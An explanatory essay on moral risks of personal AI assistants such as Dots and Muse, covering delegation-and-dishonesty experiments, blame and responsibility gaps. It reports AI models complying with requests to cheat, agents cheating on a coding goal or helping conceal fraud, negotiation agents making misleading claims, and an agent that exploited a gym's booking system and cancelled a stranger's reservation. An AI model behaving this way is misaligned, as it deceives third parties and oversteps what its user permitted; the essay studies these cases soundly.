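# Powerful Personal AI Assistants: The Moral Dangers to Users and How Users Can Keep Their Agency

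## What is a powerful personal assistant, and what could it endanger in its user?

A personal AI assistant is an AI system that remembers one user, has access to that user's accounts, and acts on the user's behalf, sometimes without waiting for a request. Current assistants run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Users delegate to such a system when they hand it a task, a decision or a judgement. People with money have long delegated to secretaries, agents and lawyers. By December 2026, two of the largest technology companies were offering something comparable to the general public for $20 a month or, for most everyday uses, for free.

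How assistants affect the conduct, judgement and character of the people who use them is a separate question from how well they do their jobs. A good assistant may be worse for its users in these respects than a bad one, because people will hand more over to it.

### How Dots and Muse work

Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, launched its assistant, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026 for people aged 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed on 29 September with Dots (a single assistant is a "dot"). The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* cites the market-research firm Sensor Tower's estimate of about 2.8 million Muse downloads in its first two weeks, and lists rival products from Microsoft, SpaceXAI and others. OpenAI at first limited Dots to its more expensive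 plans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the feature needed a lot of computing power and that starting small would help the company learn how people used it. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to its $20-a-month Plus plan (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*).

An example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* shows how the parts work together. A user's dot detects that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It looks up the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

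For this, OpenAI gives the dot its own cloud computer with a browser, so it can keep working while the user's phone is switched off. The dot gets the information it needs about the purchase from apps the user has chosen to connect. These may include email, calendar and files and, for users who want it, health and financial data. OpenAI's directory of such connections had over 4,000 entries at launch and over 10,000 by December.

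A dot also saves notes on what it learns, and at launch its users had little control over them. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reported from OpenAI's help pages that disconnecting an app stopped the dot from reading more of the app's data but did not delete the saved notes. Users could not view or edit single memories and could only reset the whole dot, which also deleted its conversations and scheduled tasks. Muse's users, by contrast, can tell it to forget particular things.

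The dot tracked television prices without being asked. OpenAI calls this kind of work "proactive research", though it is narrower than the name suggests. The dot may read connected sources and write private notes, but it may not message other people, change anything inside an app, or operate a browser or computer. Search Engine Journal noted that users have no setting to lift those limits.

Sending the refund request is an action, so it falls under approval rules, the settings that make an assistant ask its user before it takes a given kind of action. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* explains that a dot's owner can mark actions as allowed, blocked or subject to approval. An automatic review also checks anything that could affect the user's accounts or share information, and only the user can do a few jobs, such as changing a password. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026),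 Muse also checks with its user before it sends an email or buys anything, it keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do, and a separate program called Sentinel must clear whatever it sends to the internet.

However, a dot is now less likely to ask for permission its user has already given. OpenAI presents this as an improvement, and for most errands it probably is. But it also means that a single approval can cover more actions, so its wording matters more (how to set such rules well is discussed later).

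### What "very powerful" adds to a chatbot

The plainest difference between a powerful personal assistant and a chatbot is that the assistant acts. If a chatbot misunderstands a request, the user can ignore the bad answer, but an assistant that misunderstands may already have sent a message to the user's landlord.

It also retains information from one request to the next. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a paper in favour of such systems, describes a work trip that clashes with a parent–teacher meeting the user promised to attend weeks earlier. A good assistant would look for a later departure before trying to move the meeting, and would raise the clash with the user if neither could be changed. A chatbot with access only to today's request could not take the promise into account. This ability depends largely on knowledge of the user, and Meta advertises that Muse can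 act on details a person mentioned only once.

Finally, the assistant may be better at the job than its user. At launch Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called a "generational leap" in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Whether or not he is right, someone who could not have written a contract clause or worked out a tax position is badly placed to check the assistant's work, and may approve it with little understanding of what it says.

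### The case for having one

Any account of the dangers has to start by granting that these assistants have real benefits, most obviously saving time. OpenAI's examples include catching a rise in an internet bill, watching apartment listings and rearranging volunteers' shifts. It is hard to argue that anyone's character depends on doing these tasks themselves.

People who could never have paid a human aide may gain more from an assistant than those who already have one. An executive already has someone to chase the insurer, but a person with two jobs, a long illness, or a poor grasp of the language the benefits office uses usually does not. An assistant that finds the right form and fills it in before the deadline could get that person something they are owed. Such people may also gain more from an assistant's advice. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*,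 a book-length report from Google DeepMind, describe assistants that might serve as tutors, planners or research aides, and warn that people without access to them could fall behind. A free tier like Muse's partly addresses that worry.

An assistant can also benefit its user morally. Much everyday wrongdoing comes from forgetting things, such as an unpaid invoice, a friend's allergy, or a promise about a school meeting. An assistant that keeps track of these makes its user more reliable to other people. Choosing what to delegate is also a way of running one's own life, and people don't become freer by handling chores like waiting on hold with an airline themselves.

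So far, most of these benefits are supported only by companies' descriptions of their own products or by reasoning about what should follow. Tom's Guide does mention one satisfied early tester, whose dot spotted a forgotten invoice, prepared it and sent it after approval. Users' own reports of greater agency, discussed with the evidence on quarrels and life choices, are also evidence of benefits.

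### Agency, autonomy and humanity

Much of the argument depends on three terms. *Agency* is the ability to set and revise one's own goals and to act on them. *Autonomy* means governing oneself by values and reasons one would endorse on reflection. *Humanity* here means the capacities and relationships, such as judgement, care and answering for one's acts, that a machine could not supply without some loss to the person. The three usually occur together, so separating them takes a slightly artificial example.

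A man snaps at his sister over their mother's care, and she stops answering his messages. He tells his assistant to patch things up. It has access to their correspondence, so it can draw on what they quarrelled about and how she likes to be spoken to. It drafts a warm, specific apology that accepts the right share of the blame. He glances at it and approves it, and she rings him that evening.

His agency is intact, because he wanted something and it happened. His autonomy may be intact too, since he loves his sister and would want to have apologised if he thought about it. But he never asked himself what he had said or why it hurt, and she now believes that he did. Facing what one did is part of apologising, so she has unknowingly accepted a substitute for a real apology.

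What he loses depends on the details. If the assistant raises the matter unprompted, noting that his sister has been silent for three weeks and attaching a draft apology, the goal is no longer quite his. If he then approves the draft because it is there, when on reflection he would have thought that she owed him the apology, he has lost autonomy too. If he instead writes the apology himself, clumsily, and makes matters worse, his agency has failed because he did not achieve his aim, but he has not left his judgement or his care to a machine.

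Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* advises users to let a dot draft personal messages but never send them, partly because it may not grasp the nuances of a relationship. That is sensible for now, but the apology in the example was perfect, and concerns about quality weaken every few months as models improve. People have always had help with such messages, from greeting cards to friends who look over a difficult letter, and help is not a problem as long as the person does the thinking at some point. A friend would probably have asked the man what happened, and he would have had to say it aloud. An assistant could ask the same question.

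Wu and colleagues define agency in much the same way as above, adding the power to choose which decisions to delegate and to redirect the assistant when circumstances change. Their proposed measure of progress shows where the disagreement lies. They call it the Agentic Oversight Index:

AOI = U − λP

Here U is the value the assistant delivers, minus the cost of running it, on a scale from −1 to 1. P is the burden on the user of steering and checking the assistant, compared with doing the job unaided. It includes supervision time, the complexity of the decisions left to the user, and "accountability load". λ is a positive number that sets the weight of this burden. If U stays fixed, every extra minute of the user's involvement lowers the score.

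This is exactly right for the internet bill, but it counts the man's reflection on his apology as overhead. Wu and colleagues have a partial answer. Their account of delivered value includes usefulness as the user perceives it, so a man who cared about thinking the apology through could in principle raise U by doing so. They also insist that users keep the authority to revise goals and withdraw delegation at every stage. But taking responsibility for one's actions is more than a load, and a user who doesn't notice what he has lost won't count it on either side of the equation.

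### Three kinds of moral danger

Moral danger is the risk that using an assistant leads its user to do wrong, or makes the user a worse or less self-governing person. Other risks get most of the attention. If a thief uses a dot to get someone's bank details, that is a security failure. If the dot books the wrong flight, the user suffers a prudential loss, meaning a loss to their own interests. But if the user has the dot tell an insurer that the bicycle was locked when it was not, the user has lied, even though the system may have worked perfectly.

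The published safeguards for Dots and Muse deal mainly with theft and with mistakes such as booking the wrong flight. Both products hide card details and passwords from the assistant and ask before spending money. Requiring approval protects users from actions they don't want, but it doesn't help when they want the wrong thing or approve a request without reading it. Guardrails, the instructions and built-in limits meant to stop an assistant from carrying out harmful requests, may block fraud but are less likely to catch an email that is shabby but not fraudulent.

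*Doing wrong through the assistant* is the most familiar moral danger, since people have long used agents to do things they would be ashamed to do themselves. Meta says that Muse can negotiate for its users and help them sell a car for more. If a seller asks for the best possible price without asking how the assistant will get it, the assistant may not tell the buyer about a faulty gearbox. Gabriel and colleagues had such cases in mind when they wrote that assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal" to their users. They describe alignment, the fit between an AI system's behaviour and the right goals or values, as a relation among the assistant, user, developer and society. On this view, an assistant that unduly favours its user at everyone else's expense is misaligned, even if the user is pleased.

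*Being changed by using the assistant* can happen without a victim or a bad act. Skills fade without practice, and patience may too. The DeepMind report raises the concern that people who get used to a companion that always agrees and never makes demands will come to expect the same from other people.

*Being governed by the assistant* concerns who controls the user's life. Gabriel and colleagues ask how people "in thrall to beneficent assistants" could be sure that they were in control of their own lives, and they point out that the developer has commercial goals too. They tentatively propose that an assistant should benefit the user when the user asks and in the way the user expects. The first condition is already hard to apply to Dots, because OpenAI promises that they will find ways to help before anyone asks. An assistant that reads the user's mail overnight and reports in the morning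 influences what the user thinks about that day.

Being changed is different from being governed, though the two are easy to confuse. A man who freely decides to stop writing difficult letters, and after some years can no longer write them, has changed without anyone governing him. A woman who buys whatever her assistant lists first may be governed every day even though her character stays the same.

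### What was still hypothetical in 2024

Most of these concerns were written down before the products existed. The DeepMind report aimed to be the first systematic treatment of the ethics of advanced assistants. It defined them as artificial agents with a natural-language interface whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, across one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations. The definition deliberately does not require the assistant to benefit its user. To judge relationships between users and assistants, the report used four values from human relationships: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care.

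When Gabriel and colleagues wrote their report, AI assistants had modest abilities. One of their examples, Meta AI, could hold a conversation and look things up through Bing. They expected later assistants to remember past interactions, offer help unprompted and have access to the user's calendar. They described a scientist whose assistant summarises the literature, suggests experiments, finds a free slot in the laboratory, emails possible collaborators and makes the payments, and they thought such end-to-end work might "soon be possible". Two and a half years later, a $20 subscription covers the calendar, the email and the payments. They also imagined assistants that observe their users' lives through cameras and microphones, which are only now arriving. OpenAI says it is working on dots that sit in on meetings, and Meta plans to put Muse on its glasses.

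So the forecasts about the technology have held up well, but the products' arrival on schedule does not confirm the forecasts about people. Gabriel and colleagues called their method "speculative", acknowledged that experts had done most of the writing, and asked for experiments to test their many empirical conjectures, including that users would grow dependent or lose their tolerance for other people's demands.

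## Do people behave less honestly when a machine acts for them?

Doing wrong through a machine is probably the moral danger to users that is easiest to study in a laboratory. Researchers can offer people a small profit for lying, let some of them delegate the lie to a machine, and count how many are dishonest.

Most people pass up some chances to cheat even when they could get away with it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, explain this by the moral cost of cheating. People who cheat have to see themselves as cheats, and they risk others seeing them that way too. (The Ring of Gyges, which made its wearer invisible in Plato's story, would remove only the second cost.)

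A vague instruction can make it easier to cheat through a machine. Someone who tells an agent to make as much money as possible, rather than to report a false number, hasn't stated a lie and can go on feeling honest even if the agent lies to do it. Psychologists call this feeling of separation from a wrong done through someone or something else *moral distance*. Zoe Rahwan, one of the study's lead authors, gives two examples in *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Shoplifting feels different from sending a drone into the shop to "get me that item", and telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form feels different from saying "minimize my tax burden" and ignoring how they do it.

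### The die-roll experiments

Köbis and colleagues tested this account with a standard measure of dishonesty. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and had to report each roll, earning one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In the first study, researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them, and gave the machine's users one of three ways to instruct it.

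| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | about 95% |
| Machine following rules | Wrote down which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Machine trained on examples | Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of past reports | about 50% |
| Machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

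A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study, where nobody had a choice. This suggests that the effect did not arise just because dishonest people chose to delegate.

People cheated more as the instruction became less explicit, which fits the theory. The fall from 95% to 75% is harder to explain. Köbis and colleagues had not expected rule-writing to differ much from reporting in person, because a participant who wrote "if the die shows two, report six" had spelled out the lie. Perhaps people find it easier to write one dishonest rule than to tell ten separate lies, or perhaps they cheat more readily when something else performs the act.

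The second explanation has some support. Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave participants $10 to divide between themselves and another person. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code, but this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% used it anyway, and they gave away significantly less than the others. More generous people, who presumably feel worse about keeping the money, were more likely to use it. Since participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, some may have planned to give less from the start, but they were still willing to spend extra time on an intermediary that could not earn them any money.

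### Is turning the dial really cheating?

The 15% figure depends on a strict definition of honesty. The dial had seven settings, and Köbis and colleagues counted participants as honest only if they chose "maximize accuracy". They classed anyone who stopped one notch short as a partial cheat. Some of those people may have meant only "be accurate, but keep the money in mind", and others may have avoided the end of the scale, as people answering surveys often do.

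This can't explain the whole effect, though. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement of the results, reports that between a third and a half of the dishonest dial users cheated fully. So even if only choosing "maximize profit" counts as cheating, more than a quarter of dial users cheated, compared with the 5% who cheated at all when reporting for themselves. The result also held when Köbis and colleagues relabelled the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit".

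Participants might also have misunderstood what the machine would do. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues tested this in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* by telling some participants which input caused which behaviour. These participants understood the information, but it did not make them more honest. Replacing labels such as "maximize profit" with ones such as "maximize cheating" did reduce cheating substantially.

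Participants may have known they were cheating and only wanted to avoid the word. A more innocent explanation is that they understood exactly what would happen but didn't think of it as cheating, because a researcher who offers a "maximize profit" setting seems to be giving permission to use it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and both are probably true of some people. In either case, the wording affected whether people noticed or cared that they were doing something wrong, and real assistants don't label their settings as cheating.

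### What pennies can show

A participant in the die-roll studies could gain at most 25 cents by lying, and nobody obviously suffered. Someone selling a car through an assistant might gain hundreds of dollars by lying, which is a stronger temptation, but a buyer would lose that money. It isn't clear which difference would matter more.

Köbis and colleagues point out that results on the die-roll task predict fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. This is good evidence that the task measures people's honesty, but weaker evidence about delegation. None of those findings shows that being able to give a machine a vague instruction would lead someone who reports die rolls honestly to deceive an insurer.

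The size of the gap also depends on the design. The rolls appeared on a computer screen, so participants could suspect that the researchers knew the true numbers, and this version of the task tends to make people more honest. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) used a different die-roll design, with a risk of detection and punishment, and reports cheating rates of roughly 40% to 60%. When that many people already lie for themselves, delegation can't raise the rate as much. We can therefore be more confident in the ordering of the four conditions than in the 80-point drop.

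### Instructions in ordinary language

People write or talk to Dots or Muse as they would to a human helper, rather than setting a dial. Köbis and colleagues ran further studies that are closer to this. They asked 390 people to write instructions for a human agent and for an AI model, and also to report the rolls without an agent.

About a quarter of the instructions were meant to ask for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them. Independent readers judged that 40% did. Both figures are far below the 85% found with the dial. There was also no clear evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines than from human agents, which counts against the idea that people feel freer to make a shameful request of a machine.

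The larger difference was in how often the agents complied. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them for doing what the writer had wanted. When the instructions called for full cheating, 42% of the human agents complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. About half of the human agents refused and reported the rolls honestly, even though this cost them money. The result was the same when the researchers gave people the instructions written for machines, and vice versa.

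Köbis and colleagues explain the difference with the same idea of moral cost. Human agents have to do the lying while someone else gets most of the profit, so many decide it isn't worth it. Machines have no such moral cost. However, the human agents were strangers who stood to lose at most 50 cents. A secretary who fears for their job might be much more obedient, so the comparison may exaggerate how much resistance a dishonest employer would meet from human staff.

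The researchers repeated the study with a task that had a victim. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that 35% of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross as a "tax". On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machines to declare 82.9%. This time the difference was small but statistically clear. Human agents carried out 26% of the requests to cheat fully, and GPT-4 carried out 61%.

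Hinting that an AI should cheat may be a bigger problem than asking it openly. Scientific American quotes a participant who told the agent that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad", with a smiley. Rahwan told the magazine that, when asked to cheat partially, the AI sometimes struggled with the nuance and was more dishonest than people were. A user who hints at a small exaggeration could therefore get a larger one and still feel they never asked for it.

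Even if people ask machines for no more cheating than they would ask of each other, total cheating could rise, because few people have a human agent to ask and those who do may be refused. Köbis and colleagues expect cheap, widely available delegation to increase unethical behaviour for this reason, although they note that machines may also leave more evidence.

### Guardrails and newer models

If people's refusals help keep delegated cheating down, guardrails on AI models could help too. Köbis and colleagues tested three messages as guardrails. One said that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity, one said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and one prohibited misreporting "under any circumstances". They added each message either to the system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer writes, or to the end of the user's request.

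Without any message, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. GPT-4, the oldest, mostly refused when given any of the messages. The other three still usually complied unless the outright prohibition came at the end of the user's request. In the tax game, the models complied less often even without a message, and messages in the user's request usually led to honest reports, except with Llama.

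So the most effective guardrail was a specific ban placed where the user has control. Someone who wants to cheat has no reason to add one, and a developer can't write a separate ban for every possible lie. Such a ban could still help people who want to stay honest and know they might be tempted later.

Of these models, GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the others from 2024, and there appears to be no published repeat of the experiments with the models people use now. In November 2026, *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) still cited Köbis and colleagues for the experimental evidence. Related tests of newer models suggest that the results of a repeat would depend heavily on the model. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) gave AI agents a coding goal that they could not reach honestly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, whatever their teammates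 did, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated. Nobody in that experiment was trying to get the models to lie, so it doesn't show how they would respond to a dishonest user.

The seriousness of the request matters too. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested whether AI agents would follow a company's instructions to help cover up fraud and violent crime. Many did, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Sonnet 4 consistently refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also one of the models that misreported dice rolls 98% of the time. So a model that refuses to conceal a violent crime may still tell small lies, which are the kind most users are likely to want.

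### "Get me the best deal"

The instruction "get me the best deal" is most like the dial, because it states a goal and leaves the method to the machine. It is also in ordinary language, and people asked for much less cheating when they gave instructions that way. But in the die-roll task, the only way to earn more than the dice allowed was to lie, so asking for more money was close to asking for a lie. A car seller can get a better price honestly, by waiting or by finding more buyers. This makes "get me the best deal" a more innocent request than turning the dial to "maximize profit", but also a better excuse for someone who suspects that the assistant will mislead the buyer.

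Much then depends on what the assistant does with the instruction. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had AI agents haggle with each other over cheap goods such as rice, salt and bananas, using five models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each agent had a price limit, and in some rounds only one side knew the other's limit. The researchers did not reward or train these models for lying.

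Another AI model rated the better-informed agent's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful, even against its own interest). A 1 meant the agent's statements were misleading but technically true, and a 2 meant it withheld information without lying. When only one side knew both limits, every model averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. Outright lies were rare. In a typical exchange, a seller that could have accepted $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price".

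Many people would call that ordinary haggling, and these ratings partly depend on how strictly one judges bluffing. But someone who doesn't bluff when selling things could now be bluffing through an assistant without knowing it. The misleading claims also didn't help, since the better-informed agent usually got the worse side of the deal.

Training could change that. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximise its bargaining profit, it got better deals and became less honest. One version, trained as a seller, pushed the average price above the maximum the buyer could sensibly pay. Companies that compete on how much money their assistants save users might also make them less honest without intending to.

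Users may encourage this through their choice of assistant. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent based on its past die-roll reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Someone can pick an assistant because it "gets results" without ever asking it to lie. Rahwan notes that no one can tell from a log containing "maximize my profit" whether the user had an innocent goal or was giving a veiled command to cheat, and the user may not be entirely sure either. Whether the user is to blame for the result is a separate question.

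### When delegation makes people cooperate

People don't always behave worse when they delegate. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment using a game that resembles the problem of preventing climate change. Six players each start with 40 units of money and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that they all lose everything. Each player would like the others to pay, but if too many hold back, everyone will probably lose the money they kept.

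When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When they chose one of five artificial agents to play for them, 13 of 15 did, and when they programmed their own agent, 7 of 8 did. These samples are so small that if three more of the 15 groups had failed, their success rate would have matched that of the groups who played for themselves. Some players also ended up with much more money than others.

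Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the agents worked as commitment devices. A player who sees others holding back may feel betrayed and stop paying, whereas an agent keeps to the plan its user made beforehand. Players tended to choose cooperative agents, even though the agents were labelled only with letters and nothing marked any of them as fair. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) presents this result alongside the findings of Köbis and colleagues and other experiments in which people bargained more fairly through programmed agents.

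Two differences between the experiments help reconcile their results. Players in the collective-risk game had a selfish reason to cooperate, because they would probably lose their money if the group failed, while people reporting dice rolls had no selfish reason to be honest. People who programmed an agent for the collective-risk game also had to decide in advance how it should behave in each situation. This is less like setting a goal on a dial than like writing rules for reporting the dice, which was the form of delegation that produced the most honesty.

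The benefit may come from deciding in advance rather than from using a machine. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe earlier work by de Melo and colleagues in which people behaved more fairly when they programmed an agent, and just as fairly when they only wrote down beforehand what they would do in each situation. If so, an assistant could make its user more honest by asking them to decide on the method as well as the goal. A seller who has to choose whether the assistant will mention the faulty gearbox can't avoid thinking about it. This would take up some of the time that people hope to save by delegating. Most participants in the collective-risk game and 74% of those in the language studies said they would rather do the task themselves next time.

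### When the machine suggests the lie

So far the dishonest idea has come from the user or from an agent pursuing the user's goal, but an assistant that gives advice could also suggest it first. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,800 people to roll a die in private and report the result. The number they reported set a payment of between 50 pence and £3, though only one in ten people received the money. Before reporting, most of them read short advice that encouraged either honesty or lying, written either by people or by the language model GPT-J.

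Honest reports would average 3.5. People who received no advice reported 3.98 on average, so some were already lying. AI advice to lie raised the average to 4.59, and human advice to lie had the same effect. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI made no difference. Those who had read advice to lie also rated lying as more common and easier to justify, which suggests the advice gave them an excuse.

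AI advice to be honest had no effect, with an average of 4.00, even though participants had room to be more honest. People who want the money may look for a reason to take it and ignore reasons not to. GPT-J was weak by current standards, and its short advice was written without any information about the reader. An assistant with information about its user could make a better case for honesty, or for lying. Today's assistants may seldom recommend an outright lie, but one that offers to "strengthen" an insurance claim could give the user the same kind of excuse.

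## Who is to blame when an assistant does wrong on its user's behalf?

A user who hints that a little cheating would be welcome can be blamed for the hint. Blame is harder to assign when the user wanted nothing improper but the assistant acted improperly anyway. This can happen because no request states everything the person means by it. Someone who asks a friend for a coffee, for example, doesn't add that the friend mustn't take one from a stranger.

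The coffee example comes from Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, an essay by a security expert and a computer scientist. A friend would work out the rest from common sense, or ask. They compare AI agents to the genies of folklore, which grant a wish exactly as worded, and propose a *genie coefficient* to measure the gap between what a user asked for and what the agent did. (The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, a measure of economic inequality.)

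An agent might take a request too literally, such as by changing the phone number of a user who complained about spam calls. Or it might do exactly what the user wanted but harm other people, such as by breaking into an airline's database to get a seat on a sold-out flight. Schneier and Raghavan give no formula for the coefficient, but they describe the tests it would need. Researchers would give agents tasks with tempting shortcuts that a reasonable person would reject, and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. They would also mark down agents that avoided failures by refusing everything or asking endless questions. EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) objects that people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared.

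The essay also argues that users should be accountable for the "plain intent" of what they asked, but that if the system violates the reasonable meaning of an instruction, the misbehaviour is the AI's and not the user's. A reader of Schneier's blog replied that a company that builds a bridge from steel it knows to be unreliable can't excuse the collapse by saying it never meant the bridge to fall. The reader is right that people are often to blame for harm they didn't intend, but the comparison assumes that users know how unreliable their assistants are, and many don't.

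### What happened at the gym

Schneier and Raghavan's later essay, *AIs as Modern Genies*, mentions an agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The original reports describe a smaller incident.

Andrew Bird, whom Men's Fitness identifies as head of AI at the Australian technology company Affinda, asked an AI agent to book popular gym classes. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on its own, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Bird wrote in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* that the agent had found flaws in the booking software and could use them to book classes months too early and cancel other members' reservations. He did not say in the post that it had cancelled any.

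That detail emerged on 10 August 2026, when the Australian broadcaster ABC reported the agent's messages. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reposted BBC report, gives the order of events in April. The agent first told Bird that it had got round the limit on advance bookings. Bird, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, then asked whether it could move him up. It replied that it had tested a cancellation on the person at the top of the list and it had worked, so Bird was now third. He asked it to put the person back, but it couldn't.

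One stranger lost a place on a waiting list, and there is no evidence that Bird got into the class as a result. Even the evidence for the lost place is thin. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* lists only Bird's post and the ABC story as sources, and Bird has since deleted the post and declined to speak to the BBC. Some commenters on *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) doubted that the incident happened at all. The case is still useful because it is easy to see how each step could happen to someone else.

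### Knowledge and control

Philosophers usually say people can be held responsible for something only if they knew what they were doing, or were in a position to know, and had enough control over it.

When the agent booked classes too early, Bird met neither condition. He had handed over a chore and had no particular reason to expect a break-in. (If he kept the bookings once he knew how the agent had got them, that was his own choice.)

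Bird's blame for the cancellation is less clear. By then he knew that the agent had got round one of the gym's rules, and he responded by asking it for another advantage. People usually move up a waiting list only when someone ahead of them drops out, so the agent had few honest ways to help. On the other hand, he asked whether it could be done, and a human assistant would probably have answered the question before doing anything. Bird told ABC that he had no intention of cancelling anyone's spot, and his attempt to reverse the cancellation supports his account.

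He also had only partial control. He could have told the agent to ask before changing anything, but he couldn't undo what it had done.

If Bird didn't foresee the cancellation, we can still ask whether he should have. Philosophers call it *culpable ignorance* when someone is to blame for not knowing something. Lawyers who file documents containing material that an AI tool made up are a clear example. They may believe what they file, but checking it is their job, and American courts have fined some of them between $1,000 and $15,000.

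Nobody has a professional duty to check a gym booking, though a head of AI could be expected to know more about agents than most gym-goers. Bird wrote that agents often discover paths nobody asked them to look for, but he presented this as a lesson from the incident, so it doesn't show what he knew beforehand. It seems fair to blame him a little for the cancellation and not at all for the first surprise. The next person to give an agent such a job has less excuse, because the story has been in the news.

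Criminal law can require more than culpable ignorance. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System*, for the relevant Australian offences the prosecution must prove that the person knew the access or the change was unauthorised. There were no reports of charges.

A user can also have a duty to put things right without being to blame. Bird had the agent report the flaw, which may have protected other members, but IBTimes UK found nothing to suggest that anyone told the stranger what had happened. Bird told ABC that he "didn't beat myself up about it", which seems a reasonable response to a lost place on a waiting list. But he didn't need to feel guilty to act, and a phone call to the gym might have got the stranger's place back.

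### Why permission for a task doesn't cover every means

Bird gave the agent the job of making the booking, but that permission wouldn't normally cover whatever the booking required. The Prindle Institute's essay *When You Withdraw Permission From an AI Agent, Who Has to Listen?* points out that lending someone a car for an errand doesn't authorise every journey. Similarly, TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil* says that asking an assistant to organise your finances doesn't authorise it to move your money.

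In those examples the user could have given the wider permission, but Bird couldn't have, because he had no right to give up the stranger's place on the list. Even if he had told the agent to do whatever it took, the cancellation would have been just as wrong, and he would have been more to blame for it.

Users can still be to blame when their assistant does something they didn't permit. Similarly, someone who lends a car to a driver they know is reckless has done something wrong, even though they didn't authorise a crash.

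Users may also find it hard to take permission back. In the Prindle Institute's essay, a hypothetical user asks an assistant to arrange a repair for an elderly neighbour, then cancels when she changes her mind. The screen shows that the task has stopped, but the contractor's system already has the work order. The user is still nominally responsible for the errand but can no longer control it in practice.

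### Is the user like an employer?

The law can already make people answer for wrongs they neither ordered nor foresaw. In English law and systems descended from it, employers must generally compensate anyone their employees wrong in the course of their job, even if the employer was careful. One common justification is that whoever benefits from the work should also bear its risks. That reasoning applies fairly well to assistants. Bird, for example, stood to gain from a shorter waiting list.

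Employers have traditionally not been liable when an employee goes off on "a frolic of his own", as an English judge put it in 1834. But an assistant that cancels a stranger's place to help its user is closer to an employee who does the assigned job in an outrageous way, and employers often do have to pay for the harm that causes.

The analogy between users and employers is weaker on control. An employer can train, discipline and dismiss staff, while the user of a commercial assistant depends on a model that its developer trained and can change overnight. That is a reason for the developer to bear some of the cost. Employers' liability also determines only who pays. When a delivery driver runs someone over, the employer's insurer may pay, but there is still a driver to blame. If an assistant causes the harm, there may be no equivalent person to blame.

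### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it to some degree. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it has learned since it left the factory, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict it. He concluded that such machines do some harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. He thought society would have to either give up these machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

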